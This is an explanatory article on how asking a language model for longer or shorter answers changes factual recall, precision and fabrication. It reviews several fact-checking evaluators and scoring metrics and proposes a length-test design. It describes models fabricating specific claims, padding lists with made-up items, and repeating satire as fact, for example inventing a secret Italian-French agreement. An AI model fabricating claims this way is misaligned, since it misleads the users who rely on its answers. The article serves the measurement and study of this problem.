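# How requested output length affects factual recall and fabrication in language models

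## What changes when a model is asked to write more

A user can set the length of a language model's answer by adding "in about 100 words" or "in about 500 words" to the question. A longer answer normally includes true facts that a short one leaves out, but it also includes more false claims, and these tend to make up a larger share of all the claims in the answer.

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone, without search or supplied documents. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared answering this way to a closed-book exam, and looking things up to an open-book one. They tested T5, a Google model that is tiny by present standards. Its score on one set of quiz questions rose from 29% for a version with 220 million weights to 50% for one with 11 billion. They also noted that open-book systems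 typically give some indication of what they consulted, while T5 had the drawback of giving none and producing realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

The *requested length* is the number of words or items that the prompt asks for, which may differ from the length the model delivers. Every prediction depends on the prompt, so a request for 500 words can alter an answer from its first sentence. How far ahead a model plans is less clear. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) points out that current models predict token by token with no text structure laid down beforehand, unlike older systems that planned their content explicitly. However, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, candidate rhyme words were already active before the model began the second line of a couplet, which suggests some planning. That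 planning covered only one line of verse, far less than outlining a biography would require.

Asking a model for a longer answer can change the facts it gives as well as add to them. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, which was asked for about 100 words and then about 200. The model took the most probable token at every step, so random sampling does not explain the differences. The shorter biography gives his birthplace as the Baramulla district, while the longer one gives only the region of Jammu and Kashmir. The shorter one also gives February 2010 as the date he became Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh. The longer one gives 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as an error. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, so it does not show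 how often such changes happen.

### One biography at two lengths

The example here is an invented botanist, Agnes Tarrow, who has one long entry in a biographical dictionary and few other mentions in print. All the numbers about her are illustrative and did not come from a model.

The 100-word answer opens with "Agnes Tarrow (1861–1934) was a Scottish botanist who collected mosses in Newfoundland." That sentence contains six *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a reader can check separately: her nationality, her profession, two dates, what she collected and where. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this unit because whole sentences were too coarse. In biographies by the ChatGPT of that time, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Tarrow's longer biography includes such a sentence: "In 1902 she married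 the surveyor Hugh Pell, with whom she had three daughters." The dictionary confirms the marriage and Pell's profession but gives a different year and two daughters, so it would be wrong to mark the whole sentence either true or false.

Suppose that the dictionary entry contains 120 atomic facts, and that a checker compares both answers with it.

| Illustrative figures | About 100 words requested | About 500 words requested |
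|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts in the answer | 20 | 76 |
| Supported by the entry | 18 | 57 |
| Not supported | 2 | 19 |
| Factual precision | 90% | 75% |
| Factual recall, out of 120 | 15% | 47.5% |

*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's atomic facts that a reliable source supports, here 18 out of 20 for the shorter answer and 57 out of 76 for the longer one. *Factual recall* is the share of the available facts that an answer includes, here 18 and 57 out of the 120 in the entry.

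In the table, asking for more raises the number of true facts from 18 to 57 but lowers their share from 90% to 75%. Both changes depend on *marginal precision*, the factual precision of only those facts that a longer answer adds to a shorter one. Suppose 16 of the short answer's 20 facts reappear in the long one, 15 of them supported. The long answer then adds 60 new facts, and if the entry supports 42 of these, marginal precision is 70%. Because this is below 90%, the additions lower the average, but they still contribute far more true facts than the three that the long answer leaves out. Together, the two answers contain 60 of the 120 facts in the entry. This drop in precision is larger than real measurements suggest. For GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues measured a fall of about four percentage points between 100 and 500 words.

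High precision with low recall is easy to produce. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England in which nearly everything is correct, but which never explains how she got back into the line of succession and came to the throne. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports the opposite case in a comparison of six models on prompts covering 38 topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the most claims and had the highest recall (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini wrote far fewer claims but had nearly as high recall (42.6%) and the highest precision (38.6%). This comparison doesn't measure how a longer request affects any one model, because all six were given the same prompts, but it does suggest that writing more is only one way to increase recall.

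Recall figures depend on what counts as the full set of facts. Jafari and colleagues build theirs from documents retrieved for each question, and can weight it so that core biographical facts count for more than peripheral ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a complete list as infeasible for open-ended questions and counts supported facts up to a fixed number K. With K set at 60, Tarrow's short biography has a recall of 30%, double the figure in the table. Spataru and colleagues use "recall" to mean the share of a full-length answer's correct facts that remain when they cut the answer short. Applied loosely to Tarrow, that would be 15 out of 57, or 26%. None of these definitions is wrong, but a recall figure means very little unless its full set is given. The choice also affects combined scores. In a worked example in *FactReasoner* (2025), with K at 7,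 an answer with a precision of only 0.43 gets a combined score of 0.57.

For some questions, no list of required facts exists. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, where two answers naming different dishes can be equally good. Its scoring scheme also treats a false statement as worse than an omission, giving 1 point for a fact that is present, 0 for one that is missing and −2 for one that is contradicted. A simpler version, applied to Tarrow's biographies, adds 1 point for each true claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for each false or unsupported one. The long answer wins 19 to 14 if the penalty is 2 points, but the short answer wins 12 to 0 if it is 3.

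Precision also doesn't depend on where the errors fall in an answer. Suppose that 16 of the 19 unsupported facts in the long biography are among its last 26. The first 50 facts are then 94% correct and the rest only 38%. This is *semantic drift*, the pattern in which an answer is mostly correct up to some point and mostly wrong after it. Spataru and colleagues measure it by trying every possible split, averaging the share of correct facts before it with the share of incorrect facts after it, and keeping the highest result. Splitting Tarrow's biography after the fiftieth fact gives a score of 0.78, which is also the average they found for biographies by Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. If the same 19 errors were spread evenly, the score would be around 0.5, but precision would still be 75%.

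Drift describes a pattern in the text without explaining its cause. One possible cause is *fact exhaustion*, in which a model has used up the facts it recalls reliably and continues with less certain ones. One way to look for it is to plot a *yield curve*, which shows the number of distinct correct facts obtained against the length or number of answers requested. Tarrow's curve has only two points so far, but it is already flattening. The first hundred words yield 18 correct facts, and each further hundred adds a little under ten.

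### Why a fact is missing

The short biography leaves out 102 of the 120 facts in Tarrow's entry. The model never learned some of them, because the training text did not contain them or because training did not encode them strongly enough. It learned others but fails to retrieve them when prompted. It could easily have stated still others, but they did not fit in 100 words.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, told the first two apart using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each of 13 models the original text up to just before the fact. If the model could supply the fact in most of its attempts, they counted it as encoded, or stored in the weights. They then asked about the same fact without that context, in two phrasings and in both directions (where a band played its first concert, and which band played its first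 concert there). A model that passed the first test and failed the second had the fact but could not recall it, which was common even in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study used short questions about facts from Wikipedia. For a person as obscure as Tarrow, the share of facts that a model never learned could well be larger.

There is weaker evidence that models omit facts for brevity. Zhao and colleagues propose that short answers draw on a model's more reliable knowledge, while longer ones require details in which it has less confidence. They infer this from the generated text and acknowledge that they could not examine the model's internal knowledge directly. Follow-up questions can help a user tell omission from failed retrieval or missing knowledge. If the model answers "Hugh Pell" every time it is asked "Whom did Agnes Tarrow marry?", it could retrieve the fact and the short biography omitted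 it. If it gives other names, but completes the sentence correctly when given the preceding paragraph of the dictionary entry, retrieval failed. If neither method works, the model probably never learned the fact, though another wording might have produced it.

The effect of requesting a longer answer depends on why a fact was missing from the shorter one. If the model omitted the fact for lack of space, a longer answer gives it room. If the model failed to retrieve the fact, writing more may help, since the model predicts each new sentence from the text so far, and a mention of St John's might cue it to recall the wedding there. Extra length can't help with facts the model never learned, but the model still has to fill the space. Some of what it adds will be padding, like the remark in Kakru's longer biography that a commitment to justice and fairness marked his tenure. Such padding gives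 a checker little to verify, whereas *It's All Training* (2026) notes, in describing its own scoring, that models that make more specific claims face more checks.

The more serious outcome is *fabrication*, in which the model makes up a specific claim and states it as fact. Most of the literature calls this hallucination. An unsupported claim may instead be true but missing from the dictionary, or it may repeat someone else's mistake from the training data. Anthropic traces the tendency to fabricate to training in which the model must always guess the next word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, its researchers found a mechanism that makes the model decline to answer by default, and a second that switches this off when the model recognises a name. The second can misfire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then gives a plausible but untrue answer.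 Anthropic's tests did not vary the length of the answer, but one would expect the misfire with a minor botanist whose name appears in a few lists, and a request for 500 words about her would give the model more room to fabricate.

### Recall from parameters only

The discussion so far has concerned facts that a model recalls from its parameters. When a model can search or is given documents, the facts available to it depend on what those documents contain, and it can also make errors by finding the wrong document or misreading the right one. A model's performance with search is a poor guide to how much it can recall without it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of Google benchmarks, tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on both abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second when it answered from its parameters and thirteenth when it used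 a search tool. The two tests use different questions, so this comparison relies on the model's ranks rather than the difference between its scores.

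## Ways of asking for more, and what to hold constant

Besides raising the word target, a user who wants to know more about Agnes Tarrow can ask for 30 facts, reply "What else?" to a short answer, ask separately about her childhood and her expeditions, or ask the same question five times and pool the answers. A reasoning model, which writes hidden reasoning before it replies, can also generate far more text while the visible answer stays at 100 words. Each of these methods changes something besides length, so a tester who mixes them can't tell which change produced the result.

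| Request | What changes besides length | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word target ("about 500 words") | The choice, order and wording of facts, from the first sentence on | How do precision and recall change when the same question gets a longer answer? |
| Number of items ("list 30 facts") | The format, and whether enough true items exist | How many correct items come before false or repeated ones? |
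| Follow-up ("What else?") | The first answer becomes part of the prompt, which now implies that there is more to tell | What can the model add to a given answer, and how accurate are the additions? |
| Separate requests by subtopic | The user picks the topics, and each answer starts afresh | Does the model know things that it left out of a general answer? |
| Repeated independent samples | Chance differences in wording, and the number of attempts | Which facts recur, and how many distinct ones appear without longer answers? |
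| More hidden reasoning, same short answer | The amount of working before the answer | Does extra working help when the visible length stays the same? |

A word target is the easiest of these to vary, because only one number in the prompt changes, but the model writes a new answer each time. To find marginal precision, the tester has to match the facts in the long answer against those in the short one, and some facts from the short answer will have changed or disappeared, as Kakru's birthplace did. A follow-up question leaves the first answer as it was, so anything new in the second is an addition. But "What else?" implies that there is more to tell. "Do you know anything else about her?" is fairer, because the model can answer "no".

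Requests by subtopic change what an answer is about as well as its length. If a model had learned a lot about Tarrow's mosses and nothing about her childhood, 200 words on each would differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to length. Zhao and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two settings whose pooled answers covered the same topics at the same total length. In one setting, they asked GPT-4o for about 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate prompt, about 400 on the person's career. In the other, they used two prompts that each asked for about 200 words on each topic, with the order of the topics reversed in the second prompt. The settings therefore differed only in how much the model had to write on one topic at a stretch.

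Repeated samples differ reliably only if the model's *temperature* is above zero. This setting controls how readily the model picks a token other than the most probable one, and it also affects accuracy. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) give the example of a correct fact whose first token has a probability of 0.51. A model that always picks the most probable token will output the fact every time, while one that samples may miss it almost half the time. When they raised the temperature of Pythia-12B, an open research model from 2023, it gave fewer correct answers and more false ones. A comparison between five short samples and one long answer therefore needs to use the same temperature for both.

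Hidden reasoning complicates any test of visible length. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given a set length, it wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft if the count was wrong. A 100-word biography may therefore be cut down from a longer draft, and the extra reasoning might also help the model recall facts. An experiment should vary either the requested length or the reasoning effort and keep the other fixed.

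### Fixed counts and open lists

To see what models do when they run out of facts, Ivgi and colleagues asked for more answers than exist. One prompt was "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1 to start the list. The rings have five colours, so a model that completes the list has to fill the other 20 places with wrong colours or repeats. None of the 95 questions in their main set had more than 15 correct answers, and the models often filled the surplus places with made-up answers and repeats.

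A model can pad a 500-word answer with general remarks, but the fifteenth item on a list of Tarrow's books has to be a title, even if she wrote only two. The tester often doesn't know how many true items exist. A request for 15 books would be harmless for a prolific novelist, but the model could complete Tarrow's list only with books she didn't write. Those errors would make the model seem to know less about obscure people than it does.

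An open list avoids this. With the prompt "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:", the model can stop after five, though it may not. When Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from their prompts, the average number of false answers still rose from 2.9 to 6.2 as the Pythia models got larger, while repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7. These models weren't trained to follow instructions, and models that are trained to do so are more likely to end a list early. But nearly all the instruction-trained models gave more false answers when told to give only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. The newest models in these tests were from the Llama 3 family of 2024, so current chat models may respond better.

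The prompt "List up to 30 facts" is a possible compromise because it sets a maximum without requiring the model to reach it. The model may still treat the maximum as a target, so the tester should record how many facts the model lists.

### How closely models keep to a requested length

A length test works only if the model writes roughly as much as the prompt requests. Zhang and colleagues tested whether 26 models do this, the newest from the first half of 2025. They combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), and with three instructions, which required the answer to be equal to, at most or at least the target length. Their main measure is *length deviation*, the delivered length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. If a model writes 400 words when the prompt requests 500, the deviation is −20%.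 They also convert deviation into a score out of 100 that penalises short answers more heavily, reasoning that a reader can delete surplus text. Under the "equal to" instruction with a 500-word target, a 400-word answer scores 37 and a 600-word answer scores 67.

With that instruction, GPT-4o missed the target by 31% on average. The best of the 26 models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, missed by 13%. These averages include requests for thousands of words, where every model did badly, so they probably overstate the error for requests between 100 and 500 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 to 37 as the target rose from 256 to 2,048 words, and no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. GPT-4o scored 97 with "at most", but that instruction is a poor way to set length because an answer far short of the limit also satisfies it.

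Results from other tasks vary. In *BeLLMan* (2025), several models summarised 100 research papers in 100 to 1,000 words, ten times for each length, and GPT-4o kept closest to the target. The comparison uses median lengths, which hide the variation between individual answers, and the models had a source text to draw on. A model writing about Tarrow from memory may run short because it has few facts to include. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found most models reasonably accurate on stories of up to about 10,000 tokens, but a model can always extend a story by adding a scene. For GPT-5-mini, *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists requests for 10 to 50 words as a good strategy and warns that requests for 100, 200 or 250 often fail. It also advises against setting length by paragraphs or sentences alone, because their lengths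 vary. A short pilot on the model in question is therefore more useful than a published average.

The wording of the request matters even for recent models. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Leaving out the two Gemini models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right number 49.5% of the time, while "Avoid using any number of words other than N", which means the same thing, succeeded 28.9% of the time. The average miss was less than one word with the first wording, which would hardly matter in a test of longer answers, but about three words with the second. In a comparison of nine models, a positively worded sentence with the number at the end succeeded 36.7% of the time, against 54.9% for the standard wording. The study's short answers can't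 show how much wording would shift answers of 500 words, but it is easy to keep the sentence identical and change only the number.

The tester also has to count the words, because a model's own count is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their answers, GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the requested number even when its text was a different length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that the estimates of three small models got worse as their texts grew longer.

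Suppose a model writes 120 words when the prompt requests 100, and 400 when it requests 500. Actual length then increases a little over threefold instead of fivefold, so a plot of precision against requested length will understate how fast precision falls with each extra word. *Plan-and-Write* (2025), which tested eight targets from 20 to 5,000 words, summarises such misses as *mean absolute percentage deviation*, the average size of the miss as a percentage of the target. In this example it is 20%, which does not show that one answer was too long and the other too short. Recording the deviation at each length with its sign is better because it keeps this information.

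The main comparison should be between requested lengths for the same subject, with delivered lengths reported alongside. The tester sets the requested length, but the delivered length depends partly on how much the model knows. If the model writes 480 words about a famous judge but stops after 250 about Tarrow, sorting answers by delivered length puts famous people among the long answers and makes long answers look more accurate than they are.

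### Concise answers and false premises

"Answer briefly" is also a length request, and one prominent result suggests that it makes models less accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark by Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. The benchmark covered 17 models without hidden reasoning, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers varied the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Neutral versions told the model, for instance, that its task was to answer the user's questions, and one version had no system prompt. Concise versions told it to answer "briefly", "in a few words" or similar. Of the 876 test items, 446 used a concise version and 430 a neutral one.

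The concise instructions significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and all three Claude models. The largest drop was 20%. The other six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant change.

The questions came from satirical websites such as The Onion and from ironic forum posts, and many treat an invented event as real. One asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. In a sample answer, a model named Italy and made up a confidential agreement between the two governments. Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also judged all the answers by majority vote. A model passed if it rejected the invented event or said it did not know of it. Where the question was reasonable and only the original answer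 was a joke, any reply that did not repeat the joke passed, even a false one. The score therefore measures whether models repeat satire as fact rather than factual precision.

Most of the task was thus to correct or reject a false premise, which isn't needed when a user asks for a biography of a real person. A model that has to be brief may drop the correction and answer the question as it stands, whereas in a short biography it can keep to the facts it recalls best. GPT-4o showed both effects, as its shorter biographies were more precise, but concise instructions made it more likely to present satire as fact.

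Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own commentary, that a good rebuttal usually takes more words, so a model under pressure to be brief must either give a short false answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question. This is a conjecture, since the experiment compared instructions without testing why their results differed. The scoring rules also count somewhat against it, because a seven-word answer, "I'm not aware of any such plan", would have passed. The phrase "in a few words" may instead prompt the model to treat the question as a quiz item and supply a name. Repeating the test with a fixed word limit and explicit permission to reject the question would help separate the two explanations. Dora's claim that models consistently put brevity before accuracy is too strong, since six of the 17 models showed no significant effect.

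Newer models still have trouble with false premises. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than other models on leading questions and subtle false premises. The article gives no new comparison of concise and neutral instructions, so the 20% figure applies only to the older models. A length test can avoid the problem by using questions without false premises and requesting a number of words instead of a "brief" answer.

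### A design for a length test

The design below measures how precision and recall change with requested length. It extends Zhao and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, in which the system prompt asked for "around" 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words and nothing else changed.

1. Choose 25 people at each of five levels of popularity, as Ivgi and colleagues did for their biographies. Each person needs a reference source detailed enough to check a 500-word answer, which Tarrow has in her dictionary entry. Settle the list before looking at any answers.
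2. Request the same five lengths as Zhao and colleagues. Keep the sentence and its position in the prompt the same, and change only the number.
3. Take five samples for each person at each length, every one in a new conversation. Zhao and colleagues always used the most probable token, but several samples at a moderate temperature show how much answers vary by chance. This makes 3,125 answers. A pilot with five people per level and three samples needs only 375.
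4. Fix the model version, temperature, reasoning effort and system prompt, and write them down. Some recent models restrict these settings. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Zhan and colleagues used the configurations that the providers accept, while most of their other models ran at a temperature of 0.2. Set the maximum output well above 500 words, so that it doesn't cut answers off.
5. Turn off search, memory and access to files. The developer interface is safer for this than a chat app, which may add instructions or tools of its own.
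6. Count the words in the whole visible answer by splitting it at spaces, and save the requested and delivered lengths together. Keep refusals and answers that miss the target, because discarding them would remove many of the people about whom the model knows least.

The tester should send the requests in random order so that an unannounced update to the model doesn't affect only one length. The tester should then average the five samples for each person at each length and compare the lengths person by person. The 25 answers about Tarrow all depend on what the model learned about one botanist, so they are not independent tests. The tester should also report results separately for each level of popularity, because an average that includes famous people can hide a sharp fall in precision for obscure ones.

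Two additions to the test take little extra work. The five 100-word samples for each person total about 500 words, so the tester can pool their distinct facts and compare them with those in a single 500-word answer. The tester can also continue each 100-word conversation by asking "Do you know anything else about this person?" without setting a word target. This keeps any new claims separate from the first answer and shows whether the model will stop when the prompt doesn't require it to continue.

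## Counting facts and checking them

The length test described above produces 3,125 biographies. Min and colleagues paid people about $4 per biography to check texts of 110 to 151 words. At that rate, checking all 3,125 would cost $12,500, even if longer answers cost no more to check. Most studies therefore use a language model that checks facts against an encyclopedia or search engine. This makes large tests affordable, but the model makes mistakes, and some types of mistake become more common as answers get longer.

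### From an answer to a score

An evaluator, usually a language model, first splits the answer into atomic facts. "In 1902 she married the surveyor Hugh Pell, with whom she had three daughters" becomes four: she married Hugh Pell, she married in 1902, he was a surveyor, and they had three daughters. For *DAHL*, a benchmark of biomedical questions, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o with a human annotator on 99 texts and found no significant difference in the number of facts. That is weak evidence that the splits match, because two lists of equal length can contain different facts.

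Each fact then has to make sense by itself. The evaluator has to replace "she" in "She married in 1902" with "Agnes Tarrow" before searching for it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which a checker can't judge without knowing which film it refers to.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Before splitting the text, Seo and colleagues delete repeated sentences, copies of the question, and any final sentence that the length limit cut off. Their method matches text, so it would miss reworded repeats, such as a closing line that calls Tarrow "the moss collector from Scotland". To count distinct facts, a tester also has to compare meanings, for instance by asking a model to group equivalent facts.

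The evaluator then looks for evidence and judges each fact. Most evaluators label facts either supported or unsupported, and "unsupported" includes both facts that the evidence contradicts and facts that it doesn't address. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases. Its evaluator gives every fact a starting probability of 0.5, raises or lowers it according to the passages that support or contradict the fact, and labels the fact "unverified" if the probability stays at 0.5.

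Finally, the evaluator divides the number of supported facts in each answer by the total number of facts and averages the results. The score can depend heavily on which facts are counted. Min and colleagues' annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant, for example because it depended on an earlier false claim. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and refusals made up the rest. The published precision of 58.3% excludes refusals but counts irrelevant facts as unsupported. Excluding irrelevant facts too would raise it to 64.5%. Because a model can raise its precision by refusing often or saying little, Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts.

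### Wikipedia, Google or both

FActScore, the evaluator that Min and colleagues built, compares each fact with passages from the subject's Wikipedia page. This is fast, but it can miss support for a true fact that appears only on another page. In a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, Zhao and colleagues found the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this claim as unsupported because the supporting information is on the film's Wikipedia page, not Flaherty's.

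SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google instead. It rewrites each fact to be self-contained, discards any that seem irrelevant to the question, runs five searches per fact by default and then gives a verdict. BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' evaluator, first checks each fact against a Wikipedia page. If that fails, it rewrites the fact, runs one Google search and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. It omits SAFE's relevance check because that step sometimes removes relevant facts.

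To compare the three, Zhao and colleagues used 18 biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which contained 786 atomic facts. Three annotators with full internet access judged every fact, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. All three annotators agreed on 685 facts. Their Fleiss kappa was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

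| Evaluator | Evidence | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 |
| SAFE (2024) | Five Google searches per fact | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 |
| BAFE (2025) | Wikipedia page, then one search if needed | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 |

At these rates, 3,125 biographies would cost about $210 with BAFE and $1,540 with SAFE. Checking them one after another would take 16 days with BAFE and 62 with SAFE.

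FActScore's low agreement is partly due to the design of the comparison. Min and colleagues defined precision relative to a source the user trusts, while these annotators could look anywhere. Nearly all the facts about Tarrow are in one dictionary entry, so an evaluator that consults a single document is the right choice there, as long as it consults that entry.

BAFE's lead over SAFE is 38 facts from 18 biographies, in a test run by BAFE's developers, so it could shrink on another sample. A plausible reason for the lead is that SAFE's repeated searches often return the same results. When SAFE checked whether the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, it kept finding a snippet that listed 50 nominations of all kinds, and rejected the true claim. BAFE's single search also returned a Wikipedia snippet with the correct number.

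Some facts are hard even for people to judge. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 facts on which their annotators had disagreed and attributed only 24% of the disagreements to mistakes. Many of the others came from ambiguity or from differences in strictness. For example, one annotator might accept that *City of Men* is a television series, while another has the film of the same name in mind.

### Leaving out claims that nobody can check

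FActScore and SAFE try to verify everything in an answer, including opinions and personal anecdotes. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only *verifiable claims*, which describe one event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extraction model is given each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared the extracted lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The method found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories.

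A verifiable claim can be larger than an atomic fact. VeriScore treats the founding of NVIDIA by Jensen Huang in California in 1993 as one claim, which needs support for every part. "Agnes Tarrow married the surveyor Hugh Pell in 1902" would therefore fail if only the year were unsupported, whereas scoring by atomic facts would still count the marriage and Pell's profession as supported. Because of this difference, a tester can't directly compare counts or precision figures from VeriScore with those from FActScore, and shouldn't change evaluators partway through a length test.

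Song and colleagues also had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the rest. Because so few claims were contradicted, they merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" group. They acknowledge that search snippets often can't show whether an unsupported claim is invented.

The first version of VeriScore used commercial models and cost $1,038 to score 400 GPT-4o answers, so Song and colleagues trained small open models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a later attempt to speed up the method.

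### How the choice of K decides the winner

Precision alone rewards short answers. Wei and colleagues' F1@K combines it with a form of recall that needs no list of facts. If an answer contains N facts and the evaluator finds support for S of them, then:

- precision = S / N
- recall at K = S / K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported facts at which an answer counts as complete. Tarrow's two biographies show how much depends on it.

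| | Short answer (18 of 20 supported) | Long answer (57 of 76 supported) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Recall at K = 64 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| **F1@64** | 0.43 | **0.81** |
| Recall at K = 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **F1@20** | **0.90** | 0.86 |

The long answer scores much higher at K = 64, the same at K = 22, and lower at K = 20. Once an answer has K supported facts, more of them can't raise its recall, but false ones still lower its precision. So if precision falls with length, F1@K will tend to peak near the length at which answers reach K supported facts. That peak is little evidence of which length is best for a user.

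Researchers usually derive K from the answers they are comparing. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers to one type of prompt, which gave 11 for everyday chat requests, 26 for biographies and 32 for the LongFact questions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower. Under either rule, adding 400-word and 500-word answers to a set of short ones raises K, which lowers the short answers' scores.

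Song and colleagues warn that F1@K favours longer answers. They compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The version that wrote about 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0, and the one that wrote about nine scored 43.5. They attribute the difference to the shorter answers' lower recall. In a length test, it is safer to choose K before looking at any answers, show results for several values of K and always report S and N as well.

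### Comparing an answer with a reference set

With F1@K, any K supported facts earn full recall, even if they are all trivial. FActScore has a similar limitation because it weights every fact equally, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists as one of the method's three basic assumptions. Newer recall measures start with a set of facts that a good answer should contain.

Jafari and colleagues extract these facts from the documents they retrieve for each question, group near-duplicates and keep one fact from each group. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for its importance to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and, in their main setting, add them to get the fact's weight. *Importance-weighted recall* is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the set.

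Suppose that 20 of the 120 facts in Tarrow's entry get the top mark on both ratings, which gives them a weight of 2, and the other 100 get a 2 on both, which gives them a weight of 0.5. The short biography covers 15 of the important facts and 3 of the minor ones, and the long biography covers 19 of the important facts and 38 of the minor ones. Unweighted recall more than triples, from 15% to 47.5%, but weighted recall less than doubles, from 35% to 63%, because most of the facts the long biography adds are minor.

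Jafari and colleagues tested six models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and found that they covered the few most important facts better than the full set. They also concluded that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but three of their six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact questions. Their precision figures are also hard to interpret. For biographies they range from 6% to 14%, while Zhao and colleagues measured over 90% for GPT-4o. Thin evidence is a likely reason for the low figures, since the reference sets for biographies averaged only 11.4 facts and far more claims lacked support in the retrieved documents than contradicted them.

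GAMUT, the benchmark for which Chen and colleagues devised the scoring scheme described earlier, covers newer models. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, and each question comes with about 15 checks that human annotators revised. The checks fall into three tiers: content that a correct answer must include, content that improves it and background. These carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the score. Within each tier, the score is:

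(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

If an answer about Tarrow meets five of six essential checks and leaves out the year of her death, it scores 5/6, or 0.83, in that tier. If it gives the wrong year instead, it scores 3/7, or 0.43.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the 14 models, at 58.7%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 57.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 53.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6%. Omissions were much more common than contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 39% and contradicted 3%. Part of the difficulty was recognising the subject of the photograph. When the questions named the subject and included no picture, scores rose to 73.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.5% for GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues did not vary the requested length, so these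 results can't show how many of the missing facts a longer answer would have included.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, with scores less than two points apart. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checks before people revised them, and changing the judge can't show whether this favored Gemini models.

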